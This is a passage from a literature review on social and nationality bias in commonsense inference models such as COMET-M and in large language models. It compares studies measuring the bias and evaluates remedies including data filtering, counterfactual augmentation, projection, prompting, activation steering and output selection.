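|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 3.4% | 84% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.5% | 6.4% | 74% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet | 17.8% | 11.6% | 80% | 65% |
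| Claude Haiku | 61.9% | 59.4% | 73% | 58% |

When names replaced nationality words, the models still guessed fairly often, but their guesses were much closer to a coin toss. GPT-4o made 68% as many errors as before, and Claude Haiku 96%. A name is a weaker clue than a nationality word, and sometimes a misleading one, since Mohammed is now a common name in Britain. Some stereotyping remained, which matters because a text is more likely to mention Hussein than "the Iraqi". The study also covered GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. All six models are now old, and the name test doesn't seem to have been repeated on their successors.

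In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, Di, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on six newer models, using the 34 provinces and other top-level regions of China. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus and GLM-5.2. They rated the people of each region from 1 to 5 on eight traits, such as friendliness and intelligence. They also chose, for example for a job or a university place, between two candidates who differed only in where they came from.

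For every model and trait, the ratings of the highest and lowest regions differed by at least one full point, and in some cases by three. The models largely rated people from the same regions as the most competent, and competence ratings were strongly correlated with the size of each region's economy, with an average correlation of 0.81. Warmth ratings were slightly lower for regions with larger economies.

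The choices looked even more biased than the ratings. Each region's score was the share of comparisons that its candidate won. In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and task, one region's candidate won every comparison and another's won none. Claude Sonnet 5 varied least in its ratings, but its choices were among the most uneven.

The study measures bias by the standard deviation of the scores. This would be about 0.06 for a model that chose at random. It would reach its maximum of about 0.30 for a model that always followed one fixed ranking of the regions, even if the model preferred each region only very slightly to the next. The models scored between 0.21 and 0.30, so they were close to following a fixed ranking, but the strength of their preferences is unknown. Claude Sonnet 5 therefore doesn't necessarily have strong prejudices that its ratings conceal, although a slight preference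 is as bad as a strong one for a candidate who loses every time.

A third study compares countries but doesn't test nationality words. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, collected 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German that contained stereotypes about gender, race or religion. Six models had to fill the gaps in each post, choosing between a stereotyped version and its opposite, ten times per post. The country was where the Reddit community was based, such as Canada or Australia. Reddit was also one of the sources for COMET-M, so the material is relevant, but the score needs careful reading:

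B = 2 × |X − 5| / 10

X is the number of stereotyped choices out of ten. A model that picks the stereotype either eight times or twice scores 0.6. Random choices score 0.246 on average.

The average scores were 0.279 for Australian posts, 0.220 for Canadian, 0.329 for Mexican and 0.301 for Spanish. The models' choices were thus more lopsided for the Australian posts than for the Canadian ones, but the score doesn't show whether they leaned towards the stereotype. The posts also differed in topic and wording, so Sun doesn't attribute the gap to the country. The audit covered LLaMA 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but not their newer successors.

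### Why answers and stories differ

Even when models are asked about gender directly, the answer format can change the result. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tests three small models, Gemma 3 12B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the same questions in multiple-choice, rating-scale and open formats. In one item, a girl finds her maths class too easy and a boy is afraid of failing it. Asked who is bad at maths, Gemma chose "undetermined" in the multiple-choice format, strongly disagreed on the rating scale that it was the boy, and answered "The boy" to the open question. Across the whole test, the format changed the measured bias and sometimes reversed rankings. Because all three models are small, the size of the effect in leading models is unknown.

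Leading models now do very well on BBQ (Le Jeune and colleagues cite a score of 99.7% for Claude Opus), but the models that do well on such questions still wrote stereotyped stories. One possible reason is that BBQ is public, and Pelosio and colleagues note that some models may have trained on it. Another is that BBQ's questions are easy to recognise as tests of prejudice. A model asked which of two families has a smelly house can simply answer "unknown". A request for a story about a job interview doesn't look like a test, and the model has to make up details about the hero to write a good story.

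The models can often recognise the stereotypes in their own stories. When Le Jeune and colleagues asked the 23 models to rate the associations for harm, their average ratings correlated at 0.62 with those of the British panel. The models rated gender stereotypes as slightly more harmful than people did, but rated stereotypes involving income, education and employment as less harmful. A model that checks its own stories might therefore be least reliable on these last three traits, which were among those where harmful associations were most common.

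Language models don't always favour men when they write. Kazemi and colleagues mention other studies in which models wrote mostly about women, and gpt-4o-mini's typical American story is about a woman who comes home from the big city. But the requests were different. "Write an American story" lets the model choose a genre, and small-town stories of this kind often have a heroine. A Hindi film script about somebody with a particular job may follow other conventions. Neither result shows how often language models generally write about men.

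All this complicates testing a general language model with if-then inferences. Why a Cuban doctor left the country is a direct question, and a model may answer it more carefully than it writes a story. A tester could ask for the reason 100 times, have the same model write 100 stories about the doctor, and compare how often the answers and the stories mention the government. None of these studies made this comparison for motives. *SPAGBias* (2026) used a related design to study gender and city spaces, with direct questions, the probabilities of gender words, and short stories. But only GPT-4 wrote the stories, so the design can't show whether the gap between answers and stories varies from model to model.

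### Can the bias be traced to news and blogs?

A language model reflects the texts it learned from, which may differ a good deal from the world. Rettberg and Wigers illustrate this with the word "fjord". A model trained mostly on American text will probably link it with cruises and the film *Frozen*, whereas one trained on a local Norwegian newspaper might link it with ferries, bridges and fish. Similarly, if news and blogs describe Cubans mainly as people who flee, a model could learn to associate Cubans with fleeing.

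The studies in this section can't show that this happened. Researchers can count the pronouns in COMET-M's published sentences, but OpenAI describes gpt-4o-mini's training data only vaguely. News and blogs are also mixed with books, encyclopedias and film scripts. Developers then train the model further to be helpful and inoffensive, which can also change its output. Muthukumarana and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons can't separate the effects of training data, later training and the way the model picks its words.

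The studies offer circumstantial evidence about where the biases come from. Le Jeune and colleagues found a quarter of the harmful associations in at least half of the models they tested, which came from ten companies. They suggest that the models inherited these associations from shared pretraining text and similar methods of later training, but they didn't test how much each contributed. The share of men in the scripts that Kazemi and colleagues collected approached the roughly 75% that other researchers have found in film and television. This fits the idea that the models learned from entertainment as well as news, but the percentages could be close for unrelated reasons.

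UlizaLlama3, a version of Llama 3 adapted for Swahili, was the only model that shifted towards women when it wrote. Much of the text used to adapt it came from conversations with pregnant women and new mothers. N-ATLaS, a Nigerian model with the same basic architecture but different training text, shifted strongly towards men. Kazemi and colleagues take this as a sign that training text matters. The comparison is suggestive, but the two models also differ in language and in how their developers adapted them, and UlizaLlama3's shift was only borderline statistically significant.

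To test this properly, researchers would train several copies of one model, leaving the news out of some and the blogs out of others, and then have all of them write stories from the same prompts. Ali and colleagues did something similar with Wikipedia and web pages, but their models were small and completed single sentences. With a large model the experiment would be expensive, and the copies would also need identical later training. Otherwise, a difference in how often the Cuban doctor flees could come from what the developers taught the copies about tact rather than from the text left out.

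## Reducing bias by changing the training data

Developers of commonsense models usually have to take the pretrained language model as it is, but they can clean, rewrite or extend the much smaller dataset they fine-tune it on. Researchers seem to have tested only two of these methods on COMET, filtering with a classifier and adding cultural knowledge. The evidence on the other methods comes from different kinds of text and models.

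### Removing offensive items

The simplest method is to delete openly offensive content. Annotators had flagged such content in COMET-M's data, so removing it took almost no extra work, but *COMET-M* cautions that some offensive or biased content may remain.

Larger datasets have to be filtered automatically, using either a list of forbidden words or a classifier trained to recognise abuse. Word lists are easy to run and inspect, but they miss most of the prejudice in commonsense data. Mehrabi and colleagues tested a list of favourable and unfavourable words on statements that people had already labelled. The list identified 10.5% of the prejudiced statements in ConceptNet and 27.6% of those in GenericsKB.

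Filters can also remove mentions of a group along with the insults. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters for pretraining text to samples of web pages and counted which people's mentions were removed. A list of sexual words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Among Western women, the filters for harmful language removed mentions of pornographic actors more than those of any other occupation, so they were partly working as intended. On these figures, the word list also lowered women's share of all mentions only slightly, from 21.5% to 21.2%.

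*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examines web sentences that at least one of four filters flagged. One filter, a list of sexual words, flagged 61.4% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. It flagged 99.3% of those that mentioned Central Americans, although a toxicity classifier flagged only 8.1% of the same sentences. Many of the sentences about Central Americans may have come from adult websites. If so, removing them would do Central Americans little harm.

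Two students read 500 sentences for the same study and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. The researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the figure for flagged text in general could be lower. All four filters also missed 2,948 sentences that a separate safety model classed as toxic or harmful in how they represented people.

COMET-M's dataset is so small that deleting even one event matters. If ten of its events involve Cubans and annotators flag two for deletion, the model loses a fifth of its training events about Cubans.

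### Keeping only neutral statements

Mehrabi and colleagues appear to have run the only filtering experiment on a commonsense model. They passed ConceptNet's entries through their sentiment and regard classifiers and kept only those labelled neutral, which removed favourable statements as well as unfavourable ones. They then trained COMET on the remaining entries with the original settings and had it complete the same relations for the same groups as before.

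The human ratings covered about 1,000 statements from each version, all about what a group is capable of, what it causes or what properties it has. Three workers judged whether each statement was valid commonsense and whether it was neutral about the group.

| Measure | Original COMET | Filtered COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral by sentiment | 62.6% | 63.2% |
| Neutral by regard | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Neutral according to people | 55.8% | 60.5% |
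| Valid according to people | 55.8% | 49.9% |
| Variance between groups, sentiment | 33.4 | 32.3 |
| Variance between groups, regard | 63.2 | 56.7 |

The filter hardly changed the classifiers' results. Regard variance fell, but a group's typical distance from the average shrank only from 7.9 to 7.5 percentage points. Among religions, the variance in sentiment rose from 69.0 to 104.3. The human raters saw a clearer improvement, perhaps because they judged only relations that invite generalisations.

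Out of every 1,000 statements, people judged 47 more to be neutral and 59 fewer to be valid. Some of the gain in neutrality may be illusory, since a statement can become neutral by becoming meaningless. The balance between neutrality and validity also depended on the kind of group.

| Groups | Neutral, original | Neutral, filtered | Valid, original | Valid, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality or origin | 55.7% | 60.2% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
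| Religion | 43.5% | 51.8% | 55.5% | 45.4% |
| Gender | 56.4% | 58.9% | 63.9% | 60.3% |
| Profession | 57.0% | 62.2% | 72.7% | 73.0% |

The filter isn't worthwhile for nationality, because the model lost more than a quarter of its valid statements and gained only 4.5 points in neutrality. For gender, both the gain and the loss were small. The filter looks worthwhile only for professions, which COMET-M's warning isn't about. Mehrabi and colleagues report results for only one model of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance variation between training runs.

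The gain was small partly because the filter had little to remove, at most about 8% of ConceptNet's statements about groups. Even when COMET was trained only on neutral entries, 37% of the statements it produced were positive or negative in sentiment. Many of these associations probably came from the pretrained weights, which the filter doesn't affect. Ill-fitting relations such as "Causes" probably contributed too.

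Tone is also a poor guide to what to remove. "Cervical cancer" counted as a negative association with "female", but it is a medical fact, and deleting it makes the knowledge base less complete without making it fairer. A stereotype that sounds neutral, such as "to pick up the children", passes the filter.

The same filter would damage ATOMIC far more, because many of its inferences are about feelings. It would delete "generous" and "appreciated" from the inferences about giving a gift, and any mention of grief from those about a funeral. A model trained on the remaining data would be poor at inferring how people feel.

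A filter can instead look for stereotypes directly. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) had one language model pick out possible stereotypes and a larger one analyse their wording, including how broadly each sentence generalises. They scored each sentence from this analysis and removed the most strongly worded stereotypes. The method works one sentence at a time, so it can miss a stereotype spread over two, as in "She is a woman. They are known to be bad drivers."

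Görge and colleagues also balanced the groups by swapping group words, then fine-tuned several models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the resulting text. The models didn't consistently do better on bias tests, which gives little reason to expect that cleaner fine-tuning data alone will produce a fairer model. They also point out that earlier researchers often compared a model trained on cleaned text with one that had no extra training, and so couldn't tell whether the cleaning or the training made the difference.

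### Replacing group words with placeholders

ATOMIC used placeholders from the start, and COMET-M's sentences could be rewritten the same way. One of the paper's examples, "John insulted Mary, so she didn't reply when he called her", would become "PersonX insulted PersonY, so PersonY didn't reply when PersonX called PersonY", which loses almost nothing that matters for an inference. But a program would have to work out whom each pronoun refers to, and *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference* notes that such programs are prone to gender bias themselves.

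Placeholders remove more useful information when they replace country names. "CountryX" would be harmless in "a flight over CountryX", but a model can't infer what a bride will wear without the location of the wedding.

Using placeholders in the training data does not remove the bias from pretraining, and users still type "she". Developers can work around this by also replacing such words in the user's sentence, as researchers did when they used COMET to study GPT-2's stories, but other clues to gender remain.

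Neutral wording doesn't always balance a text, either. Görge and colleagues compared a collection of web pages, news and Wikipedia articles with a version in which other researchers had replaced gendered words with neutral ones. They measured the imbalance as

DR = ½ Σ |cᵢ/C − 1/M|

where cᵢ is the number of words that refer to group i, C is the total for all groups, and M is the number of groups. With two groups, DR is simply how far each group's share is from 50%. It fell from 0.216 to 0.145, which means that male words still made up 64.5% of the remaining gendered words, compared with 71.6% before.

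Adding training examples may reduce bias more than removing signs of a person's group. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) compares the two approaches on a program that predicts people's professions from their biographies. After the researchers removed pronouns and other overt signs of gender, the typical gap between men and women in how often the program recognised a profession was 11.2 percentage points. Adding copies of the biographies rewritten for the opposite gender produced a smaller gap without lowering accuracy. This fits Steed and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning data can outweigh a pretrained association when it contains enough examples of the group.

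### Adding copies with the group word swapped

In counterfactual data augmentation, the developer adds a copy of each training example that mentions a group, changing only which group it mentions. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) defines the method formally.

In the invented counts used earlier for COMET-M's data, 40 of the 400 events involving "he" were about family, compared with 25 of the 100 involving "she". If we add a copy of every event with the pronoun swapped, each pronoun has 500 events, of which 65 are about family. The rate is then 13% for both, so the model can no longer learn from this data to associate family events with women.

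The next table shows one swap of each kind. The doctor is invented, the Cuban vote is real, and the inferences are made up.

| | Sentence, with the target event in bold | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The doctor **left** the country after she spoke at a conference. | Reason: she wanted to be with her children. |
| Pronoun swapped | The doctor **left** the country after he spoke at a conference. | Reason: he wanted to be with his children. |
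| Original | Cubans **voted** in 2022 to allow same-sex marriage. | Effect: same-sex couples could marry for the first time. |
| Nationality swapped | Canadians **voted** in 2022 to allow same-sex marriage. | Effect: same-sex couples could marry for the first time. |

In the first pair, the inference has to change along with the sentence, or the copy would be about a man who wanted to be with "her children". Many programs make these swaps by looking up each word in a list. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, point out that this can produce ungrammatical text and misses any word that isn't on the list. If the swap is done correctly, the new sentence is as believable as the original, since nothing in it identifies the doctor. Pronoun swaps create falsehoods mostly when the sentence names a real person or describes something like giving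 birth.

The second swap turns a true sentence into a false one, because Canada's parliament had legalised same-sex marriage in 2005. News sentences often contain facts like this, since laws, elections and wars are tied to particular countries. Görge and colleagues avoid such errors by skipping sentences with political keywords or years. That rule would exclude the Cuban example, but also much of the news that prompted the warning about country names in the COMET-M paper. Görge and colleagues tested gender, religion and age, but not nationality.

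A false event may do less harm to COMET than to an ordinary language model, because COMET learns to predict the inference rather than the event, and ATOMIC's events are hypothetical. The greater danger is an inference that holds for only one of the countries, such as the effect of the vote. Developers could limit nationality swaps to events where the country makes no difference, such as holding a cup, but someone would first have to decide which events those are.

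Swapping nationalities also requires choosing a replacement, since "Cuban" has nearly 200 possible counterparts, whereas "he" has an obvious one in "she". Adding a copy for every other country would swamp the rest of the dataset, so a developer would probably pick one or two at random.

For pronouns, *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that compiling the word pairs can be expensive and that the training data roughly doubles. Neither problem is a serious obstacle for COMET-M, which has only 21,454 training inferences. ATOMIC would grow from 877,000 inferences to about 1.75 million, and its developers would first have to replace PersonX with pronouns, because the dataset has almost no pronouns to swap.

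A more serious problem is that the model may get worse at language. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several small models on news commentary with the genders swapped. The stereotype score below is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a stereotype to its opposite, so 50 means no preference. The language score is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one.

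| Model | Training | Stereotype score | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none added | 60.0 | 79.9 |
| BERT | plain swaps | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| BERT | swaps with added context | 57.8 | 78.7 |
| GPT-2 | none added | 63.2 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2 | plain swaps | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2 | swaps with added context | 56.1 | 75.3 |

Training on plain swaps lowered BERT's language ability by 11.5 points and made it only slightly less stereotyped. Parihar and colleagues recovered most of the loss by having a larger model, Llama 3, rewrite each swapped sentence with more context. They then dropped the 30% of sentences that the smaller model found most ambiguous.

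The comparison includes no model trained on the same news text without swaps, which is the flaw Görge and colleagues describe. The extra training itself could have caused some or all of the loss in language ability. Adding context would also be risky for if-then data, because a new detail in the sentence could make the original inference wrong.

Nobody appears to have tested augmentation or any other rebalancing on ATOMIC or similar data. In 2021, *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference* suggested augmenting COMET's training data but left it to future work. COMET-M's dataset would be a good place to start, because it is small and already contains pronouns.

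### Having people from more countries write the data

Developers can also change who writes the inferences. *GD-COMET* attributes COMET's North American perspective partly to the crowd workers who wrote ATOMIC. Cuban writers, for example, would presumably know more than those workers about why Cuban doctors leave.

The writing is cheap. COMET-M paid workers 20 cents per task, and each event needed two tasks, each done by two workers, so an event cost 80 cents. At that rate, 350 events about one country, roughly the number needed to tell a rate of 30% from one of 40%, would cost $280, and covering 195 countries would cost about $55,000, before platform fees and checking. Finding the writers would probably be harder, and requiring them to write in English would favour the well educated in many countries.

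*GD-COMET* adds knowledge about more cultures without hiring new writers. It first trained BART on 770,000 statements about food, drink, clothing, rituals and traditions around the world, which other researchers had extracted from web pages, and then trained it on ATOMIC 2020 as usual. Ten graduate students, two from each of five countries, rated the model's inferences about their own culture from 0 to 3.

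The average rating for avoiding stereotypes rose from 2.16 to 2.54 for India and from 1.86 to 1.92 for South Korea. Ratings for cultural relevance also rose, from 2.32 to 2.62 for India and from 1.93 to 2.13 for South Korea. So, unlike the filtered COMET, the model became less stereotyped about these cultures without becoming less accurate. But the South Korean improvement in avoiding stereotypes could easily be chance, since there were only two raters and 20 test sentences per country. The sentences were also about customs, so the ratings don't show whether the model would infer fairer motives for a Cuban who leaves the country.

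*GD-COMET* acknowledges that web pages about a culture can contain stereotypes of it. It suggests filtering them out with the methods of Mehrabi and colleagues, but this could lower quality again.

Recruiting by country has limits as well. Writers from a single region could fill the whole quota for India, which would repeat the problem that *Common to Whom?* criticises. New writers would also still be responding to sentences from the news. If most of the sentences about Cubans describe people fleeing, even Cuban writers will mostly explain why people flee.

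No one seems to have tested whether inferences written by local writers make a commonsense model less biased. A researcher could ask writers in Cuba and in the United States to write inferences for the same sentences about Cubans, train one copy of COMET on each group's inferences, and run the same swap test on both copies.

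## Reducing bias by changing the trained model or its output

Training on cleaner data often leaves the associations from pretraining in place. Developers can also alter the numbers the trained model computes, add words to its input or choose among its outputs. Nobody appears to have tried any of these methods on COMET to reduce bias. The closest experiment used a related model that answers multiple-choice questions about social situations.

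### Finding biased words in wrong answers

*SODAPOP* (An, Li and colleagues, 2022) starts from Social IQa, a collection of 37,000 questions about everyday situations created by some of the researchers behind ATOMIC. Each question has a short context, one right answer and two wrong ones. After fine-tuning on these questions, BERT chose the right answer 60.5% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

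The researchers then changed the name in each question, using 220 first names typical of African American, European American, Asian or Hispanic women and men. They also generated new wrong answers by using RoBERTa to replace up to three words of the right answer. In one context, somebody's words shock everyone, and the right description of the speaker is "a very aggressive and talkative person". The new wrong answers included "a pretty smart and sensitive person" and "a very secretive and arrogant person". The researchers produced 19.2 million questions from fifty contexts, all asking for a description of the named person.

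If wrong answers containing "violent" mislead the model more often about Latoya than about Emily, the model probably associates the word more strongly with names like Latoya. The success rate of a word w for a name n is

SR(w, n) = (wrong answers containing w that the model chose) / (all wrong answers containing w)

counting only questions with that name. The relative difference compares two groups of names, A and B:

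RD(w, A, B) = (S_A − S_B) / [(S_A + S_B) / 2]

where S_A and S_B are the word's average success rates in the two groups. Suppose "violent" misleads the model 20.8% of the time for one group and 20.0% for the other. The relative difference is then 0.8 / 20.4, or about 0.039.

An and colleagues compared African American women's names with European American women's and found that the word "violent" misled the model about 4% more often for the African American names. This difference is small, but randomly regrouping the names would produce one as large only about once in 100,000 tries.

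The other words are harder to interpret. "Dead" also misled the model more often for African American women's names, and "outgoing" and "funny" did so for European American women's names, but "innocent" had the largest difference towards African American women. Among European Americans, "married" and "pregnant" misled the model more often for men's names and "leader" for women's, which is the reverse of the usual stereotype. The researchers do not explain this. The pattern was clearer within a single context, where the top words were "vicious" and "brutal" for African American women and "educated" and "caring" for European American women.

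### Removing a direction from the model's representations

One of the remedies that An and colleagues tested was iterative nullspace projection (INLP). A language model represents a name or sentence as a vector, and INLP tries to remove the part of the vector that reveals the person's group. The developer first trains a simple classifier to predict, say, race from the vectors. Its weights form another vector, w, which points in the direction that best separates the groups. The developer then subtracts from each vector h the part that lies along w:

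h′ = h − [(h · w) / (w · w)] w

For example, if h is (2, 1) and w is (1, 1), then h · w is 3 and w · w is 2. Subtracting 1.5 times w from h leaves h′ = (0.5, −0.5), and h′ · w is zero. The set of vectors whose product with w is zero is called the nullspace of w. After the subtraction, every other vector is in this nullspace too, so the classifier can no longer tell the groups apart. Other directions may still contain clues to race, so the developer trains a new classifier, removes its direction too, and repeats this until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

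To test the result, the researchers listed the success rates of 443 words for each name. A program then sorted the names into two clusters using only these rates. If the clusters match the real groups perfectly (an accuracy of 1), the model treats the groups very differently. The ideal accuracy is 0.5.

The researchers also tested three other remedies. SentenceDebias subtracts a direction found using a list of group words. Dropout repeats the pretraining with more of the model's connections randomly switched off. Counterfactual data augmentation trains the model on copies of text with the group words swapped.

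| Names compared | No remedy | INLP, race | INLP, gender | SentenceDebias | Dropout | Swapped copies, race | Swapped copies, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European American women and men | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| African American women and men | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| European and African American women | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
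| European and African American men | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Removing race with INLP left African American and European American women as easy to separate as before. It made African American women and men easier to separate, raising the accuracy from 0.58 to 0.86, further from the ideal. Even the version of INLP meant to remove gender raised this accuracy, to 0.90.

These two jumps may exaggerate the harm. Each group had only 25 names, and a tiny change in the data can make a clustering program produce a quite different split. Of the 16 pairs of groups in the full results, the race version of INLP changed only one other, by 0.02. The relative difference for "violent" rose only from 0.039 to 0.041. INLP probably had little effect, good or bad, on the model's answers.

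SentenceDebias changed none of the 16 results. Training on gender-swapped copies gave the largest improvement, lowering the accuracy of distinguishing between European American women and men from 0.98 to 0.88, but it also raised the accuracy for European American and Hispanic men from 0.64 to 0.82.

The experiment supports only limited conclusions about COMET-M. It used names rather than pronouns and didn't test nationality. A multiple-choice model picks from given answers, whereas COMET-M writes its own. BERT is an old model, and *Fairness Pruning* (2026) describes INLP as poorly suited to modern generative models, partly because repeated projections tend to remove other information that correlates with the group.

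Simpler projections have also done poorly on generative models. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested four remedies on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They found a gender direction by comparing pairs such as "He is" and "She is", and found directions for race, religion and profession in the same way. Subtracting the direction in one layer reduced the model's preference for stereotypes in 35% of runs, and subtracting it in five layers did so in 42.5%, whereas a remedy with no effect would do so about half the time.

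BiasEdit, which adjusts some of the model's weights until a stereotype and its opposite are about equally probable, succeeded in 72.5% of runs. Its training and test examples came from the same collection, which may have improved its result. Chand and colleagues also cite Gonen and Goldberg, who found that subtracting a direction can leave biased concepts clustered together. For example, a model might no longer have a clear gender direction but still represent "nurse" and "receptionist" as similar because of gender associations.

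### Adding positive words to the prompt

Venkit, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Nationality Bias in Text Generation*, tried a much simpler remedy for nationality bias. They had GPT-2 write 100 continuations of "The French people are", and 100 of the same opening for each of 192 other nationalities, then scored the sentiment of the stories with VADER. France had the highest average sentiment, 0.375, and South Sudan the lowest, −0.728. Common adjectives in the South Sudanese stories included "dead", "desperate" and "poor".

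Stories tended to be more positive for countries with more internet users. The average score was 0.495 for the group of countries with the most users and 0.176 for the group with the fewest. Venkit and colleagues suggest that this reflects GPT-2's training text, which came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. People in countries with few internet users would have written little of that text.

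The reported correlations, 0.818 for internet users and 0.935 for national income, make the link look more certain than it is. The averages of the four income groups alone give a correlation of almost exactly 0.935, so that figure probably describes four points, not 193 countries. The study also used each country's total number of internet users instead of their share of the population. San Marino has very few users by that measure, but it was among the five countries with the most positive stories. A group average of 0.495 is also impossible if no country scored above 0.375, so the two figures must come from different calculations.

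The researchers also scored 50 English-language news articles from or about each country. The articles for South Sudan averaged 0.169, compared with −0.728 for GPT-2. GPT-2 was much more negative about South Sudan than the news was, at least in a sample that included local reporting.

As a remedy, they put the words "hopeful" and "hardworking" before the nationality and generated new stories.

| Stories about | Without trigger words | With trigger words |
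|---|---|---|
| France | 0.375 | 0.672 |
| Libya | −0.701 | −0.055 |
| South Sudan | −0.728 | 0.170 |
| Countries with the most internet users | 0.495 | 0.351 |
| Countries with the fewest internet users | 0.176 | 0.400 |

The group with the most internet users no longer differed significantly from the others. But the gap between France and South Sudan fell only from 1.10 to 0.50, and "hardworking" is also a generalization about a whole people. The method would also be a poor fit for COMET-M, because adding a trigger word changes the input from which the model draws inferences. If a "hopeful Cuban doctor" leaves the country, the model can reasonably infer that she was hoping for something abroad.

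### Asking the model to be fair

Newer language models can follow instructions, so a developer can tell them to avoid stereotypes. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested such an instruction on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that works with both images and text, and the gender bias score of its stories fell only from 27.3 to 25.2.

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) compared several prompts on WinoBias, where the model decides which of two workers a pronoun refers to. The study measured how much more often the model chose an occupation for one pronoun than for the other, and averaged the size of this gap over all occupations. The results below are for Llama 3 8B, and the accuracy figures cover only sentences with a clear answer.

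| Prompt | Gap between "he" and "she" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 27.8% | 94.9% |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 25.8% | 94.2% |
| Explaining stereotypes before answering | 29.0% | 94.0% |
| Answering with neutral placeholders first | 5.7% | 90.3% |
| Statements that reverse the stereotypes | 9.3% | 96.0% |

The placeholder method is a little like using PersonX, except that the model then answers again with the original words. The reversed statements were of the form "most flutists are men, and most drummers are women". Irrelevant statements such as "all people are alive" left the gap at about 29%, so the content of the reversed statements must have reduced it.

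Neither method worked reliably on other models. With placeholders, the biases of Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B across occupations still correlated at 0.95 and 0.93 with their biases before any prompting. Writing the reversed statements also requires knowing the stereotype in advance, which is feasible for a list of occupations but much harder for every motive a model might generate. COMET-M doesn't follow instructions, but these prompts could still help with a chat model that writes stories or inferences for training data.

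### Editing the model's internal activations

Researchers who can run a model themselves can also change its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) did this for nationality stereotypes, such as the idea that people from a country are always late. They first added a made-up country to the model's vocabulary and trained only that word's vector on 500 paragraphs expressing the stereotype. The word then reliably triggered the stereotype.

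They then looked for the attention heads, components that pass information between words, that pushed the model towards the stereotyped answer, and switched those heads off. Their alternative was activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations:

v = average of [a(unbiased text) − a(biased text)]

Here a(·) stands for the activations in one layer, and the average is over pairs of paragraphs. The researchers tested with 92 prompts that used real countries, and another language model rated each output from 0 to 3 for how stereotyped it was.

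| Model | No remedy | Plain prompt | Prompt with explanation | Heads switched off | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.49 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.15 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Both editing methods also used the prompt with an explanation, so the prompt accounts for part of the improvement. For Gemma 2, a plain prompt did about as well as either method. The choice of which heads to switch off also made a fairly small difference. In a separate comparison on Llama 3.1 8B without a debiasing prompt, switching off random heads lowered the score from 1.49 to 1.22, and switching off a subset of the heads the method had selected lowered it to 1.14.

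Steering had more convincing results on 45 stereotypes that it hadn't been built for, including "Americans are overweight". Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.45 to 0.17 with the prompt alone and to 0.03 with the prompt and steering together. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) also reports an advantage for steering, which lowered one measure of dialect bias by 7–21% across six models, compared with 3–10% for a light form of fine-tuning.

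A model that stopped recognising nationalities would also pass these tests. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether researchers can remove a bias without erasing the knowledge behind it. They studied gender, race and education, not nationality. They had Gemma 2 9B match names to a gender or race, which requires knowledge, and match professions to the same groups, which invites stereotypes. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into thousands of features, and set the most influential ones to zero.

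Their measure of bias was the divergence between the model's answers and a reference:

KL = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / R(c)]

P(c) is the share of answers that name group c, and R(c) is the share that should name it, which is one half for gender. The measure is zero when the shares match.

For gender, the best method lowered bias by 6.1% and slightly improved name matching. For race, it lowered bias by 34.2% but made name matching 2.1% less accurate. So the model's stereotypes were at least partly separate from its knowledge of the groups. But gender bias barely changed for most professions, and the results depended heavily on the choice of features. One selection raised race bias by over 95%. The method that worked for gender and race raised education bias by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for nearly every profession.

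### Choosing among several outputs

A developer who can't change a model can have it generate several candidates and keep the best. Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, uses a second language model as a judge, which scores each candidate word:

score = α × fairness + (1 − α) × fluency

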